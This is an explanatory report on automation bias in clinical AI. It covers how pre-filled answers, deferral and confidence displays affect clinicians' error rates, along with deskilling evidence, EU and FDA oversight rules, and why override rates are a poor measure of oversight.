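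Defaults can also lead clinicians to prescribe more than a patient needs. At Montefiore Medical Center in New York, the software typically entered 30 tablets for a new opioid prescription or left the quantity blank. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial there in which half of 36 clinics and emergency departments were randomly assigned a default of ten tablets. The share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer rose by 7.6 percentage points more at those sites than at the others. The effect was much smaller than in the hepatitis trial, perhaps because prescribers have firmer views about pain relief than about a routine blood test.

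Ten tablets may have been too few for some patients. In an exploratory analysis, the lower default increased repeat prescriptions and emergency visits among patients taking the most tightly controlled opioids, compared with those taking other opioids. Another option is to have no default. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that prescribing fell after an emergency department removed its default quantity. The study compared only the four months before the change with the four months after, so other efforts to reduce opioid use may have contributed.

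A default can also save work without changing many decisions. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, a new default clearly changed prescribing only at a site where few prescribers had been following national recommendations. At a site where most already followed them, it mainly reduced typing. A hospital would want this result from pre-filling, but it requires the default to match what good clinicians would have done anyway.

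A default order is the same for every eligible patient, so clinicians can learn when it doesn't fit. An AI's suggestions differ from case to case, so they may be wrong in ways the clinician hasn't seen before.

### What do clinicians do when the AI is wrong?

Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

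| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group of radiologists chose the right category for fewer than half of the images. All three groups also didn't follow about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying.

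As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study did not include readings without AI for comparison. Some of the 12 images may have been harder than others, and inexperienced radiologists may have misjudged more of them even without AI. So the gap between the two columns is probably larger than the effect of the suggestions.

A newer pilot study, led from the University of Nottingham, included the missing comparison. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that outlined suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, for 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. For a typical reader, that is a drop from about ten of these cancers found to five or six.

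Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on these images when readers had the AI (0.44 per second instead of 0.47). This small drop seems unlikely to explain the whole loss. Readers may also have looked at some tumours and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

When the AI marked healthy tissue, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the images, up from 21% without the AI. One reason may be that the AI gave each mark a suspicion score from 0% to 100%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, but only two did with it, after it had marked three areas with scores of 10% to 35%.

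The readers therefore handled the AI's false alarms better than its misses. The pathologists who used Impetus, by contrast, rechecked negative slides in full and did not noticeably respond to pre-filled diagnoses, but they knew their tool was weaker. The Nottingham test set also contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would, so its figures show what happens when the AI is wrong rather than how well radiologists perform with AI overall.

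### Plausible text from a language model

A language model can give plausible-sounding reasons for a wrong answer. Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would resist such advice. Their trial was published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 and earlier as the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the design, the 44 participants, who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One randomly chosen group received error-free advice, while the other received advice in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors.

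About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, and those with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with good advice. Twenty hours of training therefore did not fully protect physicians from bad advice, even though reading it was optional. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be due to good advice raising scores.

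Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a more routine task, answering patients' messages. Software drafts a reply, and the physician can send it, edit it or write her own. In their simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach virus when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

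Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of physicians missed each of four errors in AI-drafted messages, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. This means that for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the message but left the error in, so an edit is weak evidence that the physician checked the draft's medical content.

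Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The study had no comparison group answering the same messages without drafts, so it is hard to say how many physicians would have recognised the clot or the ketoacidosis on their own. But all of them could read the patient's message, and a physician working from that alone would not have had a draft suggesting a stomach virus.

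In daily practice, clinicians seem to leave most drafts unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the pilot with 17.5% use, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. Clinicians who ignore a draft can't over-rely on it, so the simulation probably overstates how often wrong drafts reach patients. But the same review includes a simulated study in oncology in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, clinicians at a large hospital could harm a patient by sending only a few drafts a day without checking them.

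Low use also limits the benefit. In another study in the review, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading messages and no less time replying. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed the clinical context and could add editing work. Physicians in several pilots still said that drafts reduced their mental burden, which may be a benefit even if the drafts don't save time.

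### Which remedies work?

Designers have proposed several ways to keep the benefits of a suggestion while making its errors easier to reject. In the studies here, only marks with suspicion scores were associated with better rejection of wrong answers, and only when the error was a false alarm. Explanations made clinicians more confident but did not clearly make them more accurate. Most of the studies did not separately measure whether clinicians rejected wrong answers, so some of these methods may work better than they appear to.

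#### Answering first

A clinician who records her own answer before seeing the AI's can't anchor on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Horvitz, who designed LookOut, was one of the researchers. Some physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. Others answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's.

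| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |

The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, because the trial was large enough to detect a difference of about ten points but not three. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so physicians who kept their own first answers probably rejected more good advice than bad.

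In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer. After seeing it, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. A hospital can't count such changes unless someone records what the clinician thought beforehand. The trial can't show whether answering first protects against a wrong suggestion, because the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's answers.

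The order of the answers also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the AI despite instructions to disregard it. Software could prevent this by withholding the physician's answer until the AI has produced its own.

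The safety net in the German PRAIM study was a version of this remedy, since it appeared only after a radiologist had given her own reading. It never marked an image as normal, so it could not lead her to dismiss a cancer she had found.

#### Showing confidence

Dratsch has suggested displaying the probability of each output to reduce automation bias, according to RSNA, the North American radiological society. The Nottingham result for false alarms fits this idea, but every AI-assisted reading included the scores, so the marks alone might have had the same effect. Readers also can't learn of a tumour the AI did not mark from a score attached to a mark. They might suspect one if they saw a pre-filled "normal" with 85% confidence beside it, but only if they looked at the number. The pathologists who counted mitoses rarely opened the AI's confidence scores, so the number would have to be on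 the screen from the start.

#### Showing explanations

The program AICare predicts risks for patients with kidney failure and women with multiple pregnancies. It charts how a patient's risk has changed, lists the measurements that most influenced the prediction, and adds a summary written by a language model. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 clinicians assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record.

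| Measure | Clinicians | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in their own assessment (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Correct assessments | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The changes in confidence and workload were statistically significant, but the change in accuracy was not. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, who together made 40 assessments in each condition. They got 25 right without AICare and 29 with it. That ten-point improvement could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish whether they were right to feel more confident.

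The averages also combine opposite results for senior and junior clinicians. The five seniors improved from 14 correct assessments out of 25 to 20, while the three juniors went from 11 out of 15 to 9. These groups are tiny, but screen recordings suggest a possible reason for the difference. Seniors inspected points on the risk chart about three and a half times as often as juniors, and more often compared the patient's history with the current results. Zhu and colleagues warn that juniors may accept such a system's output passively. The recordings included only three juniors, so this explanation, too, is more a hypothesis than a finding.

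In interviews, clinicians described explanations that had exposed mistakes. One chief physician lost trust when the written summary mentioned a digestive disease that the patient's data did not show. Another distrusted a prediction that gave a kidney marker more weight than she thought it deserved. An explanation can evidently help a clinician reject an answer when the reasoning contradicts something she knows. It may help less when the reasoning is plausible but the diagnosis is wrong. A prediction may also still be right when one of the reasons given for it is poor, and a clinician who rejects it for that reason would be ignoring a correct answer.

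The control condition in the AICare study had no prediction, so the study tested the prediction, the charts and the explanations together. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which lists of influential factors often failed to improve decisions, because the lists gave users more to think about without helping them detect errors.

#### Requiring active confirmation

The physicians in Biro's simulation confirmed every message by sending it, and most still missed the errors, so requiring another click would probably not have helped them.

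A stricter design would leave the field empty and make the clinician enter the answer. Bachhuber and colleagues mention two studies that did this with opioid quantities, with mixed results. The Pennsylvania alert also required an active choice, and clinicians ordered the recommended test about half as often as when the box was already ticked. So requiring an active choice can make clinicians less likely to follow suggestions, both good and bad. If a design halves acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, it doesn't make clinicians better at telling them apart.

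The software could instead ask a question that requires looking at the case, such as which finding best supports the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues recommend this general kind of friction for inexperienced users but did not test it. Answering the question would take up some of the time that pre-filling saves.

### Is moderate confidence the worst place to pre-fill?

Errors are more common among the cases a system pre-fills than among those it handles alone. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1 of every 100 cases it handles alone and 10 of every 100 it pre-fills. If the clinician misses 65% of the errors, the lowest rate in Biro's simulation, between six and seven wrong answers get through in every 100 pre-filled cases. On accuracy alone, pre-filling helps only if she would make more errors than that with an empty form. The more errors she misses, the narrower the range in which pre-filling is worthwhile,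 as the earlier worked example showed.

Errors in this range may also be harder to spot. If the AI is uncertain because a patient's symptoms fit two diseases, the wrong one will look reasonable to the clinician too.

Clinicians may check more carefully when they know that the AI's confidence is low. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If a system handled the easy cases automatically, a larger share of the suggestions clinicians saw would be wrong, which might keep them alert. The experiments give this only limited support. Participants missed most of the errors even though 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's study and 22% of the drafts in Biro's were wrong. But they apparently had no indication of which suggestions were doubtful, so neither study tested the effect of a warning.

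Also, if the AI pre-fills only when it is moderately confident, every pre-filled answer will carry the same "please check" label, and clinicians may learn to ignore it, as they do with frequent drug alerts. A confidence percentage would be more useful, because an answer at 82% needs more checking than one at 97%. But the percentages would have to be well calibrated, or clinicians would focus on the wrong cases.

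The AI could also show competing options instead of a single answer. Most clinicians surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues wanted this when several drugs were reasonable. A list gives the clinician less reason to settle on the first diagnosis, although she may still overlook one that isn't listed.

Pre-filling may still be useful in this range if clinicians find the same cases difficult. The physicians in Everett's trial scored only 75% without AI, and an AI that was far from perfect raised their scores, mainly by preventing very poor answers. The Nottingham readers, by contrast, could find most of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it, but not when they worked with it. A hospital would therefore need to know how its clinicians perform without help on the moderate-confidence cases specifically, not just their average accuracy.

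A direct test would use only such cases and randomly give clinicians an empty form, a pre-filled answer, or a pre-filled answer with the AI's confidence beside it. The researchers would separately count how many wrong answers clinicians accepted and how many right ones they rejected.

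## How do clinicians perform on the cases the AI hands back?

The earlier worked example assumed that clinicians get 4% of deferred cases wrong, the same rate as for other cases, and the tests of CoDoC made a similar assumption. But deferred cases are probably harder than average, the deferral itself may influence clinicians, and they may be out of practice.

### Three ways to hand over a case

A system can hand a case back to the clinician with no sign that it has deferred, with a note that it has, or with the note and its uncertain answer. In the drug-switch example, the physician treating the patient with failing kidneys would get an empty order form, an empty form with a note that the program found no reliable match, or the note plus the program's best guess. With the note, she knows to take care. The guess could save her some work, but at 40% confidence it is more likely to be wrong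 than right, and she may anchor on it.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared these options using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The 198 participants, who were volunteers from an online platform and not clinicians, had to decide whether each picture contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 pictures on which an AI had deferred, 20 with each type of message. The AI's own answer was right for half of the pictures.

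| What participants saw with the picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| A note that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer | About 56.5% |
| The note and the AI's answer | About 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages in the paper. The note helped a little, perhaps because participants concentrated harder on pictures they expected to be difficult. Showing the AI's answer made them less accurate overall. Compared with no message, seeing the answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. Participants and the AI tended to struggle with the same pictures. Where the AI was wrong, participants who hadn't seen its answer were right only about half the time, so those who had seen it had little basis for rejecting it.

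This fits many surveyed prescribers' preference for seeing only the clinical data when a patient was unfamiliar to the AI. But Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts.

### Clinicians and the message "the model defers to you"

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested deferral on 259 US hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The written cases described patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of these. Each condition has its own treatment, so every patient required three decisions.

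The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw the AI's scores for all three conditions, including the wrong scores. For the other group, the software replaced the scores likely to be wrong with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only conditions where the AI was likely to be wrong.

| | Without AI | AI score shown | AI defers |
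|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Did not treat when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI deferred, clinicians avoided the unnecessary treatments that its wrong scores had caused, but they missed about as many necessary treatments as when they saw those scores. The increase in missed treatments relative to no AI was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not.

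Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The remaining scores may also have drawn their attention. If the AI gives heart failure a high score and defers on pneumonia, the physician already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking. A system that defers on a whole case, as Impetus and CoDoC do, would avoid this second problem.

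Prior experience with decision support may help clinicians when the AI defers. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision support before, the rate of missed treatments was 35% without AI and 37% when the AI deferred. Among the other 181, the rates were 30% and 43%. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the study was too small for a firm comparison.

Everyone in the study treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness towards the end of the 20-minute survey may have contributed to the missed treatments. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real system would have to rely on the AI's confidence and would show some wrong scores, so it would probably protect clinicians less well.

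In this study, the error rate rose by nearly a fifth, from 38% to 45%. If the same proportional rise applied to the earlier worked example, clinicians would get 4.7% of deferred cases wrong instead of 4%, and the AI should defer below about 77.5% confidence instead of 80%. The change is small, but the example treats all errors as equally harmful. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

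### Which patients get the hand-backs?

An AI that is less accurate for some groups of patients should defer more often on those patients. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of unfairness in a simulation where a second model, the auditor, hid the first model's poor predictions from clinicians. They concluded that hiding these predictions can improve the joint performance of clinicians and AI.

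How hiding an AI's predictions affects fairness depends on how accurately clinicians judge the same patients without them. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of younger patients and 75% of older ones, and the auditor hides all its predictions for the older group. The accuracy gap between the groups shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5 if clinicians are right about 85% of older patients, but grows to 20 if they are right about only 70%.

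Researchers running a simulation also have to assume how clinicians will react when the AI gives no prediction. If clinicians react as they did in Jabbour's study, the patients whose cases the AI hands back most often will also have the most missed treatments.

### When the easy cases are gone

A clinician who reads only the cases an AI has selected may see far more disease than usual. In the interim results of the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists found cancer in 0.6% of all women in the AI group but in 7.2% of those with the highest risk score. Those women were high-risk rather than doubtful cases, but the difference shows how much selection can change the rate of disease among the cases a clinician reads.

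Suppose a radiologist recognises 85% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women on the ordinary list, she would recall about 5 with cancer and 50 without. Among the 1,000 women with the highest AI scores, she would recall about 61 with cancer and 46 without. The same suspicious shadow is much more likely to be cancer in the high-scoring group, so she should recall those women on weaker evidence. She can do this deliberately only if she knows how the AI chose the list, which is an argument against handing cases back without telling her.

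People seem to make part of this adjustment without trying. In visual search experiments, they tend to miss more targets when targets are rare and raise more false alarms when targets are common. A list with more disease may therefore make a reader more alert, but it also gives her fewer normal images for comparison, a drawback Jia and colleagues acknowledged in their plan for bowel biopsies.

A clinician's usual accuracy is also a poor guide to her accuracy on difficult cases. The volunteers who normally label the Serengeti pictures are right about 96% of the time, but Bondi's participants labelled only 58% of deferred pictures correctly when they saw no message. The comparison exaggerates the effect of difficulty, because these were different people and the researchers had deliberately included many pictures that the AI got wrong. Even so, a hospital could greatly overestimate its clinicians'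 accuracy on deferred cases if it relied on their overall average.

The cases the AI hands back also take longer than average. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a person needs about one second for an easy picture and 5 to 10 for a difficult one. Their AI would hand back about 1,000 of 109,000 pictures a month, and checking those would take up to three hours. They compare this with 302 hours for checking every picture, but that figure allows ten seconds even for the easy ones. At one second for each easy picture, the full set would take about 33 hours. The 1% of pictures handed back would therefore account for up to a twelfth of that time. A hospital that planned its staffing from the average time per case would leave far too little time for them.

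It is less clear whether handling mostly deferred cases is more tiring. The clinicians in Jabbour's study rated cases slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than without AI (1.17). A list of difficult cases has no easy ones to give clinicians a rest, but it is also less monotonous and could be shorter. If the hospital fills the time saved with additional difficult cases, clinicians may well end the day more tired.

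### Do clinicians lose the skills they need?

The best-known evidence that they might comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI was on only some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

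| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

After the doctors began using the AI, their detection rate without it fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In this later period, the doctors did better with the AI than without it, but no better than they had done before it arrived.

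The study was observational, and other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have left doctors more tired or with less time. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Changed habits would still harm patients, but they should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

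The doctors may also have missed mainly less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063), although these were too rare to compare precisely.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice is a normal result of moving work to a reliable tool. Doctors who spend less effort on spotting growths can pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and measuring doctors' performance separately with and without it. Budzyń and two co-workers replied that their study was "hypothesis-generating".

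*Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

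| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The differences between the first and last columns were not statistically significant, but the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a meaningful loss.

The Norwegian study also measured doctors who had stopped using the AI altogether and had time to readjust, while the Polish study measured doctors who were still switching between days with and without it. Clinicians who work with graded autonomy would be closer to the Polish doctors, because the AI would help with one case and not the next.

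Practising without AI could also harm patients. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors found polyps in noticeably more patients when they had the AI. The AI did not help the experienced doctors, so switching it off for them would have done little harm.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single Japanese centre is more encouraging. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, calls the results reassuring but notes that the study included no beginners and that developers of the AI were on the research team. Doctors may also have improved through ordinary experience over the three years, which could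 hide a small loss caused by the AI.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) disputes the reassuring interpretation. In the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI, and the letter suggests that the AI distracts them with trivial growths. The study did not randomise patients, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. If the letter is right, a steady adenoma detection rate could hide a decline in finding the most serious growths.

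All these doctors had AI assistance throughout a procedure. With graded autonomy, clinicians would stop seeing many easy cases but would still work through difficult ones by themselves. They might keep the skills they need for the cases the AI hands back better than the colonoscopists did, provided they had learned those skills before the easy cases disappeared.

### Frequent hand-backs in insulin pumps

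Automated insulin pumps are an example of a system that often needs human help. The Medtronic 670G, the first commercial pump of its kind, adjusted a person's background insulin every five minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. As *Current Diabetes Technology* describes, users still had to enter the carbohydrates in their meals. They also had to check the sensor with a finger-prick test every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them. If the sensor data were doubtful, the pump could leave its automatic mode and return control to the user.

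Many users stopped using the automatic mode. *Closed-loop systems*, a review, reports that 33% of adults had stopped after 12 months and 30% of children after six months, mainly because of sensor errors and too many finger-prick tests and alarms. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, 10 of 71 children stopped. Average time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months, so the time children and their families spent managing the background insulin themselves rose from about five hours a day to about nine.

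Besides hand-backs, people stopped using such pumps because of insurance and supply problems, discomfort from wearing the devices and disappointment with the results, according to *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*. But Medtronic's next system, the 780G, reduced many of the technical demands and was much easier to use, which suggests that people objected to the extra work more than to automation itself.

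These users were patients and, for children, often their parents too. They wore the pump day and night, its alarms could wake them, and they could turn off the automatic mode themselves. Clinicians deal with hand-backs during working hours, and their hospital usually decides whether they use the system. The pump figures therefore cannot predict how many clinicians would stop using a medical AI.

Clinicians may still share the users' frustration when the AI hands back a case because of bad data. A blurred slide, an unreadable medicine label or a missing blood test can make an AI defer on a case that is medically simple. A hospital could have a technician or an assistant fix the data first, and give clinicians only the cases that need their judgement.

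## Does the right to override keep clinicians in control?

When an AI pre-fills an answer or acts alone, the clinician stays in control only if she can reject the answer or undo the action. Regulators in Europe and the United States rely on this ability in different ways.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, these include most diagnostic and decision-support AI, because an outside body must assess such products before they go on sale.

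The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it safely. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. The manufacturer must enable her to "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

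These duties won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them by a year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. The duties for devices may still change. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission has also proposed making medical device law the main framework for devices and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent.

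In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between manufacturers and the organisations that use their products. A manufacturer can put a warning on the screen, but it can't decide how many cases a radiologist reads in an hour. Making clinicians aware of the bias may also do little to prevent it. In the mitosis study, pathologists over-relied on the AI despite an on-screen warning. Twenty hours of training didn't fully protect physicians from a language model's bad advice.

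US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Under the FDA's non-binding guidance of January 2026, the software must enable a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends telling her what data the software needs, how its developers tested it, and whether any of the patient's data are missing. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify even if she can review the basis for its recommendations, so most radiology and pathology tools remain devices.

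An AI that acts alone would fail the FDA's conditions because it replaces the clinician's judgement, while a list of treatment options would usually meet them. Pre-filling is less clear, because the FDA doesn't count a specific treatment directive as decision support, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The imagined drug-switch program might therefore avoid device regulation when it pre-fills the same ingredient under another name, but not when it picks one of several reasonable drugs.

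The exemption also excludes software for urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may qualify, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours doesn't. The FDA reasons that urgency worsens automation bias, in which clinicians follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions are "time critical". Clinicians may also have little time to review the software's reasoning in a routine ten-minute appointment.

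Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance specifies how many wrong outputs a clinician should catch. Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override the AI, but that count doesn't measure how many wrong outputs they catch.

### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and clinicians override 50. Assume that each override either corrects a wrong output or makes a right one wrong. The table compares two clinics with this 5% override rate.

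| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Right outputs overridden | 0 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Errors that remain | 50 | 140 |

Overrides at clinic A halve the AI's errors, while overrides at clinic B add 40. Clinicians at B do no better than if they had picked outputs to override at random, since a random 50 would also include about 5 wrong ones.

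The clinics differ in their *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians override, and their *keep rate*, the share of right outputs that they leave in place. The catch rate is 50% at clinic A and 5% at clinic B, and the keep rate is 100% at A and 95% at B. Over-reliance lowers the catch rate, and neglect lowers the keep rate.

errors that remain = wrong outputs × (1 − catch rate) + right outputs × (1 − keep rate)

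Overrides reduce errors only if clinicians correct more errors than they introduce. This becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and clinicians correct half of them, overrides reduce errors as long as clinicians keep more than 94.4% of the 900 right outputs. If the AI makes only 10 errors, clinicians who correct half of them fix 5, so they have to keep more than 99.5% of the 990 right outputs.

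The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment rated 45.5% of images correctly when the AI was wrong and 82.3% when it was right. If they reviewed 1,000 AI outputs, 100 of them wrong, with the same accuracy, about 214 of their ratings would be wrong. That count includes wrong categories that make no difference to the patient's care.

In practice, overriding a suggestion doesn't always change whether the decision is correct. A physician may replace a wrong dose with another wrong dose, or a suitable drug with an equally good one.

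A hospital that rechecked only overrides would soon notice the problem at clinic B, where 45 of the 50 overrides were mistakes. But it would miss the errors clinicians had accepted, so it would also have to recheck a random sample of accepted outputs. In a sample of 200, it would expect 10 or 11 errors at clinic A and 20 at clinic B. Many systems also ask clinicians why they rejected a recommendation. Sutton and colleagues consider this useful if answering is quick and optional.

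### A framework that reduced overrides without clinicians

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) tested a "dynamic" confidence framework without any clinicians taking part. An "override" meant that a formula had rejected the AI's diagnosis. The paper reports that the framework reduced the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%, and that the rate was only 1.7% for outputs with 90–99% confidence.

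The team used old records of 6,689 cardiovascular cases from a Boston hospital. A language model proposed a diagnosis for each case, stated its confidence, and rated how clearly it could explain its reasoning. The formula then calculated a score:

score = a × confidence + b × similarity to the recorded diagnosis + c × length

The length term was higher for diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. A diagnosis counted as overridden if the score was below a threshold. The weights and the threshold depended on how the model had rated its own explanation. For the highest rating, the weights were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the threshold was 0.55.

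A diagnosis with the maximum confidence score of 1, the highest explanation rating and a suitable length gets 0.70 from confidence and length alone, so it passes even if it has almost nothing in common with the diagnosis in the record. The low override rate for confident outputs is therefore largely built into the formula, and it is little evidence of whether doctors would or should trust those outputs.

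The figure of 87.64% came from the framework before the team adjusted its settings. After the changes, about 3,600 more diagnoses passed. The paper doesn't report how many of these were right, so readers can't calculate a catch rate or a keep rate. The study shows more agreement between the formula and the model but doesn't show that decisions improved.

The formula would also be hard to use in practice because it needs the recorded diagnosis, which doesn't exist for a new patient until a clinician has made it. The records also included discharge summaries, which normally name the diagnosis, so the model may have had an easier task than a doctor seeing the patient for the first time.

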